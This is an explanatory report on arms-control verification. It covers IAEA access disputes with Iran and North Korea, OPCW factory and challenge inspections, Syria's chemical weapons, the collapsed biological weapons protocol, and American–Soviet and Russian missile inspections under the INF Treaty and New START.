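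The United States, Britain, France and Germany accepted that safety concerns had affected inspections, but said in a joint statement, published as the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), that there was no longer any technical or nuclear safety reason to keep inspectors out. The IAEA was ready to return at short notice, and the four states said that a state could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) takes the same position and adds that so much highly enriched uranium has no credible civilian use.

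Iran's argument is strongest for a damaged plant during an air campaign. The International Court of Justice has narrowly interpreted both treaty rules that Iran relies on, and they are a poor basis for closing undamaged sites, some of which inspectors had visited in late 2025. But a site with no technical obstacle to inspection can still be unsafe when a president is publicly threatening to bomb it. The Western states say little about that danger in their reply, and one of them was carrying out the attacks.

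Iran has also set conditions unrelated to the inspectors' safety. In November 2026 its deputy foreign minister said that the damaged sites would stay closed until the war ended permanently and Iran's demands were met, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). On 29 November the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said that the IAEA could not demand to inspect attacked sites unless it condemned the strikes. Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026) adds that Tehran also wants practical steps towards lifting sanctions.

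At the November board meeting, Grossi proposed "gradual, technical steps" towards resuming inspections. The four Western states again accused Iran of stonewalling (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, Reuters). No date for inspections of the bombed sites had emerged by the end of the month.

### A divided Security Council

The IAEA can't force its way into a building or fine a government. Its board can cut off technical assistance, and the General Conference of all member states can suspend a state's membership privileges on the board's recommendation. Iran could tolerate both, and stronger measures require a Security Council resolution, which needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, Britain, France, Russia or China.

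The Council was able to act after the previous referral, in February 2006. Russia and China voted for several rounds of sanctions over the next four years. Iran kept enriching throughout, but the sanctions gave it something to gain from the 2015 deal.

By 2026 the permanent members disagreed about whether those sanctions were still in force. The Council resolution endorsing the deal let any party to the deal bring the old sanctions back unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. No permanent member could use its veto to block this "snapback". Britain, France and Germany triggered it in August 2025, and Britain says in the United Nations' *Non-proliferation* transcript that six earlier resolutions came back into force on 28 September. Russia, China and Iran reject this, arguing that the Council's authority over the matter ended when the resolution endorsing the deal expired in October 2025.

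The dispute matters in practice because sanctions need people to administer them. The day after the board's referral, Russia and China opposed reviving the Council's sanctions committee on Iran, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). A week later they vetoed an American draft resolution on a panel of experts for the sanctions. In October they voted against discussing Iran but lost 11 to 2, with 2 abstentions, because members cannot veto the Council's agenda.

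Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a think tank on conflicts, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). The referral put the breach on the Council's record and completed a step that the IAEA's statute required. But it could not get inspectors back into Iran, and the United States was already using air strikes, its own sanctions and a naval blockade. The strikes damaged plants that inspectors could only have monitored, but also left the IAEA unable to account for the uranium those plants had produced.

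### North Korea's refusal and withdrawal

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, and the country declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. Within months, laboratory tests on samples from the Yongbyon site suggested that it had done so several times. American satellite images also showed two undeclared sites that looked like nuclear waste stores. Any waste there might have revealed how much plutonium North Korea had made.

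In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of both sites, as the safeguards agreement allowed. Romania had invited such an inspection the year before, but the IAEA had never demanded one from an unwilling state. North Korea refused, saying both were military sites, and in March it gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council on 1 April. The Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions, and China abstained.

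North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it unloaded its reactor without letting inspectors set aside the fuel rods that would have revealed the reactor's history. A deal with the United States that October froze the plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze, but they never carried out the special inspection.

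The deal collapsed in late 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of a secret enrichment programme. In December North Korea removed the IAEA's seals, disabled its cameras and expelled the inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. Inspectors returned in 2007 to monitor a new shutdown, but North Korea expelled them again in 2009.

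Since then the IAEA has monitored the country from outside. In 2020 it could tell from satellite images that Yongbyon's small reactor had probably not run since December 2018, but not whether operators had removed the fuel. The IAEA can see steam or a lorry in such images, but it can't use them to measure how much plutonium there is.

### What inspectors found before they lost access

In both countries, inspectors detected a problem that the government had tried to hide. In North Korea, a few months of sampling cast serious doubt on the country's first declaration. In Iran, uranium traces led to the non-compliance finding, and years of measurements at the declared plants produced the figure of 440.9 kg. Without those measurements, other governments would have had to rely on intelligence estimates, which Iran could have dismissed more easily.

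When North Korea removed the seals in December 2002, other governments knew within days that the freeze was over. They had nearly four years before its first nuclear test but did not prevent it. Iran's refusal is harder to interpret, because a state might keep inspectors away either to hide uranium or to protect it from bombing.

The IAEA could not make North Korea open the waste stores or make Iran explain the uranium traces. It also could not protect the Iranian sites it supervised from attack. Some Iranian officials now argue that their country gains little from the treaty. On 12 November 2026 Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, urged the government to consider leaving it, according to The Insider, a Russian news site. Iran would have to give three months' notice. Its safeguards agreement would then end too, along with the access rights it gives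 the IAEA.

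## Chemical weapons: factory visits, and a challenge inspection never used

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997. An Executive Council of 41 elected member states oversees the work of the OPCW, which is based in The Hague. Members declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, and inspectors monitored their destruction. The United States was the last to finish, in July 2023.

The ban also affects civilian industry, because factories use many of the chemicals that go into weapons. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient of inks and dyes, but a chemist can turn it into mustard gas in one step. A country with a chemical industry could start making weapons again, so the OPCW visits private factories to check that it has not.

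### Which factories inspectors visit

The convention lists the most important chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains weapons such as sarin and mustard gas, and ingredients with hardly any other use. A state may hold at most one tonne of these in total, for purposes such as medical research or testing gas masks. Schedule 2 chemicals have some industrial uses. Industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk, including phosgene, a First World War poison gas now used to make plastics. The convention also covers large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to making weapons.

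Companies report their production to their government, which sends the OPCW a declaration every year. The amount a plant handles determines whether the state must declare it and whether inspectors may visit.

| Chemicals at the plant | State must declare above (per year) | Inspectors may visit above (per year) | Notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg to 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
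| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

The secretariat carries out a first inspection of each Schedule 2 plant, then decides how often to return based on the risk. It picks the other plants at random by computer, weighted by geography and what it knows about each site. The convention limits these random visits to three a year per country plus 5 per cent of its declared plants, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 such plants can receive up to eight visits a year. A country with 1,000 can receive at most 20, covering 2 per cent of its plants, although a bigger industry has more places to hide a weapons programme.

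A visit starts with a briefing of up to three hours by the plant's managers. The inspectors then walk through the production units and judge whether the equipment fits the products the company declared. At a Schedule 2 plant, they also check the declared quantities and look for missing material. At every plant, they look for signs of undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals.

Diplomat Magazine reported that more than 80 of the convention's then 191 members had plants under these rules when the OPCW completed its 3,000th industry inspection. The OPCW made 241 industry visits a year before the Covid-19 pandemic. In its budget decision, OPCW (2025) approved 210 visits for 2026 and 241 for 2027. India (2025) had objected to the lower figure and called 241 a restoration, not an increase. The OPCW also expects its secretariat to have an "adequate number of inspectors", but the decision doesn't specify how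 many. Inspectors may visit nearly 5,000 plants worldwide, so at 210 visits a year the average plant would be inspected less than once every 20 years, though Schedule 2 plants are inspected far more often.

### How a plant protects its secrets

American chemical manufacturers helped shape these rules and supported the convention, partly because the rules let them protect their production methods. A Schedule 2 plant normally has a facility agreement that sets in advance where inspectors may go. At plants making unlisted chemicals, the state can use managed access. Inspectors see company records there only if both sides agree that this would help.

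Samples are a particular worry because a full chemical analysis could reveal a recipe. Inspectors usually analyse them at the plant, and can set their instrument to report only chemicals relevant to the convention. If the result is unclear and the state agrees, they may send a sample to an outside laboratory. According to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), these laboratories must keep passing the OPCW's proficiency tests.

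NACWC tells India's escorts to protect the plant's confidential information and to clear up any doubts that arise during the inspection. These duties can conflict, because the only way to settle a doubt may be to show the inspectors something the company wants to keep secret.

### Who pays

A state that holds chemical weapons has to pay for destroying them and for the OPCW's checks on their storage and destruction, so members that never had such weapons do not pay for those checks. All members fund visits to civilian factories through the common budget.

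In practice, the OPCW often had to wait for its money. It depended heavily on Russia and the United States, which had declared more than 90 per cent of the weapons and which it billed after inspections. In 2001 it ran short of cash, partly because reimbursements were late, and cut back its inspections. Russia also received foreign help with the cost of destroying its weapons, which was much larger than the cost of inspections.

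By 2026 the OPCW had little verification work left to bill to states. It expected €247,835 in reimbursements that year, or 0.3 per cent of its €82.9 million budget. It was still urging some states to pay outstanding verification bills, and 32 members were behind on their regular dues.

The rule also works only if the possessor has money. Syria's new government has told the other members that it lacks the funds and expertise to deal with the weapons programme it inherited. The OPCW therefore relies mainly on voluntary contributions for its Syrian mission. The 2026 budget added a special fund of €438,498. The Republic of Korea welcomed the fund as a sign of collective commitment in its *Biennial Program and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025). The members recorded that the fund sets no precedent. In September 2026 the American representative told the Security Council that a separate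 trust fund covered the mission's expected costs for 2026 and 2027.

### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

Inspectors make routine visits only to declared plants. A member that suspects a secret factory can request a challenge inspection of any place under another member's control. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site has the treaty article on who can request or block an inspection (*Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*) and the timetable (*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*).

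The accusing state sends its request to the Council and the OPCW's Director-General at the same time. The request has to name the site, preferably with exact coordinates, and give the information behind the suspicion. The Director-General acknowledges the request within an hour, and must tell the accused state which site it is at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country.

The Council has 12 hours from receiving the request to stop the inspection, and can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Three quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, must vote to stop the inspection, so it goes ahead if eleven or more do not. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.

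No inspector may be a national of either state. The OPCW could probably assemble a team in time, since the International Peace Institute (2017) reports that it can send one to investigate an alleged chemical attack within 24 hours. The deadlines at an undeclared site then run from the team's arrival at the point of entry:

| Hours after arrival | What the inspected state must have done |
|---|---|
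| 12 | Begun recording all vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 | Accepted the perimeter the accuser requested, or proposed another |
| 36 | Taken the inspectors to the perimeter |
| 108 | Given them access inside |

The alternative perimeter has to enclose the whole of the requested one, so the host can't use it to leave out a suspicious building. But a wider perimeter keeps the inspectors further away while the two sides negotiate. If they still disagree 72 hours after the inspectors reach the host's alternative perimeter, it becomes final.

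A host can keep inspectors out of an undeclared site for five days, including the 12 hours' notice, without breaking the rules. At a declared chemical plant, the team must reach the perimeter within 24 hours and can then be held for no more than three hours for a briefing. The host therefore gets more time at the sites where a secret programme is most likely to be.

Inspectors can limit what the host does in those days. From the perimeter they photograph traffic, check departing lorries and take samples of air, soil and waste water. They may not search people or private cars leaving the site, so someone could drive away with documents or a small flask. Removing every trace of a nerve agent would be harder. In 1992 investigators took soil from a Kurdish village in Iraq that had been attacked four years earlier, and British analysts found breakdown products of sarin in it.

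Once inside, the team has up to 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more. The host must allow "the greatest degree of access" but may take steps to protect national security. It can cover equipment, admit only one inspector to a sensitive room, or limit a chemical test to whether listed chemicals are present. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that what it withheld is unrelated to the accusation, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look in from the doorway.

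The host may also refuse the observer whom the accuser is allowed to send, but the final report will record the refusal. The host may not refuse the inspection itself or use secrecy to conceal a breach. A 1998 American law conflicts with the convention by letting the President refuse any inspection that he decides may threaten national security, an exception the convention does not contain.

The team reports its findings and how well the host cooperated. The Council then considers whether the host broke the convention and whether the accuser abused its right. An accuser that abused its right may have to pay part of the cost.

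### Why no state has asked for one

Gade (2013), a former chief inspector at the OPCW, considers the challenge inspection the most significant part of the convention. No member has requested one. The voting rule probably doesn't explain this, because an inspection is hard to block.

An accuser first needs a place to inspect, and many don't have one. In February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden said that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin from a South American frog. They had analysed samples from his body, but could not work out from these which building to search.

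Short of a challenge inspection, members can ask the accused state for an explanation, which is due within ten days, or invite the OPCW to help with their own investigation. Inspectors have visited Ukraine three times at its invitation and confirmed tear gas in samples from the battlefield, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). But a victim can invite inspectors only to its own territory, so they cannot inspect the suspect's factories this way.

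A state that can name a suspect site still risks an inspection that finds nothing. The accused state might have moved the weapons during the five days, or the intelligence might have been wrong, and in either case finding nothing would help the accused. The accuser also has to disclose some of its evidence, which may expose its sources. It may worry that the accused will respond by demanding an inspection of one of the accuser's military laboratories.

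These worries help explain why the United States has publicly accused several members of breaches without requesting an inspection. The clearest missed opportunity was in April 2018, when the United States, Britain and France bombed sites in Syria a week after a chemical attack on Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. One target was a research centre at Barzah that OPCW inspectors had visited the year before without finding a breach. A challenge inspection could have tested the claim that the centre was still part of the weapons programme. But the allies also wanted to punish the attack and deter another, which an inspection would not have done.

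Syria is strong evidence against the more optimistic explanation, that nobody needs to use challenge inspections because the threat of one deters cheating. It kept undeclared weapons for more than a decade while any other member could have demanded an inspection. Some officials and analysts have long warned that the threat would lose credibility if no one carried it out. Disuse also makes the first request harder, because the accused state would see it as an exceptional insult.

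The secretariat can't break the deadlock. In March 2026 the Director-General told the Council that he had no authority to investigate alleged chemical attacks in Sudan on his own initiative, and that no sufficiently substantiated request had arrived.

### Syria under Assad

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, and while the United States was threatening air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, according to Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy*. The chemicals left the country in 2014, and other states destroyed them.

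The inspectors did this work during Syria's civil war. In the first weeks they reached 21 of the 23 declared sites and judged the others too dangerous to visit. Syrian staff filmed one of those two sites for them with sealed cameras. In May 2014 attackers hit an inspection convoy with a roadside bomb and gunfire.

Removing the declared stock kept it from both the government and the rebels, but the inspectors came to doubt that Syria had declared everything. They listed 26 unresolved issues in its declarations, and only seven had been settled by March 2026. Bashar al-Assad's government controlled the documents and witnesses that could have settled the others. From 2021 it also refused a visa to one of the OPCW's experts, and the talks stopped for more than two years.

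OPCW investigators concluded that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons at Ltamenah in March 2017. According to HSToday, the OPCW's Council reasoned that Syria could not have declared and destroyed all its weapons if it was still using them. In 2021 OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights, which they had never done before. Assad's government still did not give a full account of its weapons.

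### Syria after Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors in. Between March 2025 and March 2026 they visited 20 locations, several more than once. Over 100 places may have been part of the weapons programme. In January 2026 the government also handed over 34 boxes of documents.

Evidence could still disappear before inspectors reached it. In August 2025, experts from Syria's old programme told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Syria and the OPCW postponed a visit because the area was unsafe, and the OPCW asked the government to leave the cylinders where they were. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. The next day, Syrian officials said they had been removed on 24 December and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard, where the inspectors found parts that may have come from them.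 Syria promised an investigation. Whether the loss was careless or deliberate, the inspectors can no longer establish what the cylinders held.

War in the region interrupted the work again in March. Further visits were on hold, according to a UN briefing in Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026), although OPCW teams continued interviewing people and reading documents. Syria's UN ambassador later said repeated Israeli attacks had led to cancelled visits and endangered the teams.

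Inspectors made their main discovery in May, finding dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria's representative to the OPCW said there were more than 70, along with ingredients for sarin. In June Syria amended its declaration to add a production facility, a chemical for making nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites. The Council restored Syria's voting rights in July and approved a plan to destroy some of the weapons at Al Qutayfah, north of Damascus, as Hiru News' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* reports.

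In August inspectors watched 42 aerial bombs being destroyed, the first verified destruction of Syrian chemical munitions since 2014, according to a briefing in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). The bombs were empty, so destroying them removed a means of delivering chemical agents but none of the agents themselves.

Russia, Assad's former ally, still accuses the OPCW secretariat of politicising the case. Russia's UN ambassador says in The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026) that the OPCW dragged out questions about Syria's declaration for more than a decade. The discoveries of 2026 are strong evidence against this accusation, because they show that the declaration was incomplete.

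The search was still going on in late November. Earlier that month inspectors had identified more equipment probably connected with making or using chemical weapons, Asharq Al-Awsat reports, and Syria had by then handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents. On 24 November the OPCW's new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, praised the government's cooperation (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). The inspectors had much the same treaty rights under Assad, but they found these weapons only after he was replaced by a government that wanted them found.

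### The biological weapons protocol that failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1995 the members began negotiating a protocol to add declarations and visits, and by spring 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a complete draft. Under the draft, inspectors would have visited a random selection of declared laboratories and factories, and could have investigated suspected breaches.

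In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said further changes to the text could not fix it. The United States argued first that the visits would not catch cheats. A vaccine factory and a germ weapons factory can use the same equipment, a secret plant can be small, and its staff can clean it quickly. A visit that found nothing might make a cheating state look compliant.

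The American government also feared that visitors to its large programme of defence against germ weapons might learn which diseases its troops were not protected against. Drug companies worried about losing valuable strains of microbes, because a competitor could grow one from a tiny sample. American officials also thought that some members wanted to use the protocol to weaken controls on exports of biological equipment.

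European governments had hoped to adopt the draft protocol despite its weaknesses. Its supporters replied that visits did not need to catch every cheat, since a state with a secret programme would have to keep a false story consistent across declarations, records and staff interviews. UN inspectors had found such an inconsistency in Iraq, which had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals needed. This evidence helped force Iraq to admit in 1995 that it had had a biological weapons programme. But those inspectors worked under Security Council orders after a war, with much wider powers than the protocol offered.

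Supporters answered the objection about secrecy by pointing out that the draft let the host control access during random visits, and that drug companies already admitted government safety inspectors. They also complained that American negotiators had helped weaken the visits, which the American government now called too weak. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed secret American defence projects, including a small germ factory built from commercial parts and a plan to make a stronger strain of anthrax. Critics suspected that the government had rejected the protocol partly to avoid declaring such work.

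Stricter visits would catch more cheats but also expose more secrets, so meeting one American objection strengthens the other. Both objections can still be true, and the problem is worse in biology than in chemistry. A chemical inspector can test for sarin without learning a company's recipe, but a germ strain may be both the evidence and the secret. The argument is weaker against declarations and visits without sampling, which could have revealed something about a state's activities at less risk to companies.

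On the last day of the Biological Weapons Convention's review conference in December 2001, the United States proposed ending the mandate of the group negotiating verification measures, and the conference broke up without agreement. A year later the members settled for annual talks. In 2022 they set up a working group that again covers verification, but the convention still has no inspectors.

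## American and Soviet missile inspections: two rivals inspecting each other

The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missiles directly, without an international secretariat. The inspections began under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987. The treaty banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. By May 1991 the two countries had eliminated 2,692 of them, and each had sent inspectors to watch the other do it.

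### Why Moscow refused for forty years

Soviet governments had treated on-site inspection as spying since the 1940s. When President Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that each country let the other photograph it from the air, Nikita Khrushchev dismissed the idea as espionage. Moscow also had military reasons to refuse inspections. The United States published a good deal about its forces, so Soviet inspectors would have learned less than American ones. Around 1960, secrecy also hid how few long-range missiles the Soviet Union had.

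The refusal limited what the two countries could agree on. In the nuclear test ban talks of 1962 and 1963, Moscow offered two or three inspections a year and Washington wanted at least seven. The treaty they signed left underground tests legal, because outsiders could not reliably tell small ones from earthquakes. The missile agreements of 1972 covered what satellites could count, mainly silos and submarines. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them.

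Satellites were less useful against the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile that crews could hide and quickly redeploy. NATO responded by stationing new American missiles in Western Europe from late 1983. Some of these could reach Soviet territory within minutes, which gave Moscow a strong reason to give up its own missiles in exchange for their removal. Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, also wanted to spend less on weapons and needed Western governments to trust him.

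In September 1986 the Soviet Union accepted inspections of military exercises under a European agreement. A month later, at a summit in Reykjavik, it agreed in principle to intrusive inspections of missiles. By July 1987 it had also accepted inspections of missile stocks and an exchange of data, according to the history published with the treaty in the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

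American negotiators had asked for the right to inspect suspicious sites almost anywhere. After the Soviet Union agreed, the Americans dropped the demand in the summer of 1987 because their intelligence agencies and defence companies did not want Soviet inspectors choosing which buildings to enter. INF inspectors could therefore visit only places that the two governments had listed.

### Inspecting the listed bases

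In the summer of 1988 each side checked the other's opening declaration by counting missiles and launchers at the listed sites. Each could then make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all.

The team leader named the site only after landing, and the host had to get the inspectors there within nine hours. Up to ten inspectors then had 24 hours to inspect it. They could look inside any building, vehicle or container big enough to hold the smallest banned item, but could only measure smaller ones from the outside. This size rule let a base keep most of its secrets. If something remained unclear, the host photographed it with the inspectors' instant camera and each side kept a print.

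Many of the missiles were based in other countries, including Britain, West Germany and Czechoslovakia. The scholarly chapter *Implementing the INF-Treaty* notes that inspections there also required those countries' consent.

### The gates at Votkinsk and Magna

The treaty banned the SS-20 and other missiles. It let each side build one type of permitted missile with a stage that looked from the outside like a stage of a banned missile, as long as the two stages were not interchangeable. The treaty does not name the permitted missile, but the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an official American history, identifies it as the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the Soviet Union assembled at Votkinsk, near the Urals.

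Votkinsk had also assembled SS-20s, so the United States wanted to be sure that none were leaving the plant passed off as SS-25s. The two missiles had similar first stages, canisters and railway wagons. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. The SS-25's second stage was 3.07 metres long, only 20 centimetres longer than the SS-20's.

Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's factories for 13 years. On 2 July 1988, the first 24 American inspectors arrived in Votkinsk, then a city closed to foreigners, and 21 Soviet inspectors arrived in Magna, Utah. Both teams could watch the factory gates day and night and patrol the perimeter, but they could not enter the factory.

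Every vehicle large enough to hold a banned missile had to leave through one gate, which could have no more than one road and one railway line. The treaty's inspection protocol sets out what the inspectors could do there:

| Vehicle leaving the plant | What inspectors could do |
|---|---|
| Too small or too light to hold a banned missile or its longest stage | Weigh and measure it |
| Big and heavy enough, but declared to contain no such missile | Look inside; the host had to show that any large covered object was not a banned missile |
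| Declared to contain a missile at least as large and heavy as a banned one | Weigh, measure and scan the canister; look inside eight canisters a year |

At Votkinsk, the Americans used an X-ray scanner, and a cable pulled the railway wagons through it. They also chose which canisters to open, so the Soviet Union could not know in advance which missiles they would see directly. An SS-20 without its canister might have fitted into a smaller container that the Americans had agreed not to inspect. To close this gap, the Soviet Union promised in May 1988 that nothing of that size would leave the plant.

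The gate rules did not prevent every dispute. In March 1990 the Soviets moved three missiles out of Votkinsk without letting the Americans scan them, because the two governments still disagreed about how to use the new equipment. They resolved this through talks, and the scanning went ahead.

The Soviet inspectors at Magna had less to discover. The plant had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile until 1987, and the United States built no permitted missile that resembled it. The United States offered the site for reciprocity. After the second year, if the Soviet Union went 12 months without assembling a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, both sides would lose the right to monitor the plant gates until assembly resumed.

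### How radiation gave away the number of warheads

An X-ray scanner at a factory could not check missiles once they were in the field. The United States worried that a canister on an SS-25 launcher might contain an SS-20. As the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* explains, the SS-20 carried three nuclear warheads and the SS-25 carried one.

Plutonium in a warhead emits neutrons, and fast neutrons can pass through the wall of a canister. Inspectors measured the neutron intensity from outside, and three warheads gave a different reading from one. A detailed measurement of other radiation might have revealed the design of the Soviet warhead, but a neutron reading revealed much less.

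The protocol provided for these measurements during inspections of bases but not at the factory gates, where they would have been little use because missiles normally received their warheads later. *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, notes that measuring radiation was the INF Treaty's only verification measure that dealt with a weapon's nuclear parts. The treaty required each side to destroy missiles and launchers but let it remove and keep the nuclear material from the warheads.

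### Living beside the factory, and paying for it

The Soviet inspectors at Magna lived in flats in West Jordan, a suburb of Salt Lake City, and the Americans lived near the Votkinsk plant. Both groups could travel up to 50 km from their site with their escorts' permission, but only for leisure. Their homes and offices had the same legal protection as a diplomat's.

The inspecting country paid for nearly everything at its permanent post, including the inspectors' meals, lodging, local transport and medical care, according to the copy of the protocol published by the Federation of American Scientists. The host supplied electricity, water, concrete and timber for the monitoring station but could charge for them. Outside the fence, the inspecting country could build three small buildings for its data centre and headquarters, and one larger building for storage.

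For short visits, the host country provided food, lodging and local transport. The inspectors flew in on their own government's aircraft, and their government paid for the fuel and servicing. Each country was both host and visitor, so the costs of short visits partly balanced out. There was no shared budget that other states could underfund, and inspectors did not depend on the country they were inspecting for their salaries.

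Each side gave the other lists of up to 200 proposed inspectors. A proposed resident inspector could come unless the host objected within 20 days. Inspectors for short visits needed the host's explicit agreement. The host could also have an inspector removed if it determined that he had broken the inspection rules.

### A New START inspection from notice to count

START I, a 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, kept American inspectors at the Votkinsk missile factory until the treaty expired in December 2009. Its successor, New START, took effect in February 2011 and ended permanent monitoring at the factory gate. Russia instead had to notify the United States before each new missile left the factory. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* counts two types of inspection under the new treaty, compared with nine under START I.

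New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. Ten of these (Type One) could take place at bases for missiles, submarines or bombers in service. The other eight (Type Two) were for sites such as storage depots and test ranges, which held only weapons that were not deployed.

For a Type One visit to a Russian missile base, the United States gave at least 32 hours' notice of its team's arrival but did not say which base. Under the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities*, a country also had ten days to object to a type of aircraft that the other proposed to use. The team leader named the base only after the Americans had landed at an agreed airport and Russian escorts had examined their equipment. Russia then had about an hour to stop moving the weapons covered by the inspection into or out of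 the base.

At the base, the Russian officers told the inspectors how many missiles were there and how many warheads each one carried. The inspectors compared this with the database that the two governments updated every six months. They could also check the unique serial number on each missile or bomber. The inspectors then picked one missile, and the Russians opened its front end so that the inspectors could count the warheads, which were covered to hide their details. If the Russians said an object on the missile was not nuclear, the inspectors could test it with a neutron detector.

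Counting real warheads was a major change from START I, which had assigned a fixed number to each type of missile even if some missiles carried fewer. Under those rules, the United States counted as having more than 5,900 deployed warheads in July 2009, when the Pentagon put the true figure below 2,200.

Inspectors checked one missile at a time, but repeated random checks could still expose widespread cheating. If Russia had put extra warheads on one missile in ten, and the Americans had spent all ten of a year's Type One inspections on randomly chosen missiles, they would have had about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one overloaded missile that year. The chance would have been lower if they had used some inspections on bomber bases, and a few extra warheads on a single missile would probably have escaped them. A violation large enough to change the military balance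 would have been much harder to hide for several years.

Inspectors had protections similar to those of diplomats, as they had under the INF Treaty. The host country could not arrest them or search their papers, and their immunity for official acts continued after they went home. Under the INF rules, only the inspector's own government could waive this immunity.

### Why two rivals kept opening their bases

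The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections under New START and continued them after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, so the system did not depend on good relations alone. Each government knew that if it obstructed the other's inspectors, its own might be obstructed in return. Each had also negotiated the rules knowing it would be both host and visitor, which discouraged it from demanding access it would not give. Unlike the whaling nations, the two rivals had no shared interest in ignoring each other's violations.

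The missiles also suited this kind of checking. A missile more than ten metres long needs a special vehicle and a large building, and only a few factories can make one. Inspectors could count the missiles without learning how they worked. Warheads are much smaller, and New START's limit covered only deployed ones. Neither side let the other inspect its stored warheads.

Satellites covered the areas where inspectors had no right to go. They could spot a new base or missiles on the move, while inspectors could look under a roof or a nose cone. The INF Treaty combined the two methods. When one side asked, the other had six hours to open the sheds at a base for mobile intercontinental missiles and move the missiles into the open. The missiles had to stay there until 12 hours after the request so that the asking side's satellites could see them. Each side could make six such requests a year, for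 at most the treaty's first three years.

Even combined, these checks missed some missiles. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23s, a type the INF Treaty banned. The Soviet Union had supplied them before the treaty and left them off its declaration. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had some too. INF inspectors had no right to look for them at unlisted bases. Those countries later chose to destroy the missiles, outside the INF inspection system.

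The INF Treaty's inspections ended in 2001, after the agreed 13 years, but its missile ban continued. The United States later accused Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The treaty's commission was only a forum for the two governments to talk, so nobody could rule on the dispute. The United States withdrew, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019, according to NTI, an American nuclear security organisation.

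### How reciprocity stopped working

The two countries paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and had not resumed them when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. That August, Russia formally barred inspectors from its bases. It said that Western sanctions and closed airspace kept Russian inspectors from reaching the United States, so inspections would be one-sided. American officials replied that Russian inspectors could still travel. In January 2023, the United States declared that Russia was breaching the treaty by refusing inspections.

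Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation the next month. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), he argued that Russia could not admit American inspectors to its nuclear sites while the United States and its allies were openly seeking its defeat in Ukraine. Ukrainian drones had recently struck a Russian bomber base, and Putin accused the West of helping with such attacks. Russia promised to keep to the limits on weapons. No inspector had visited either country's bases since the pandemic began, although Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) dates the refusal of inspections to 2023.

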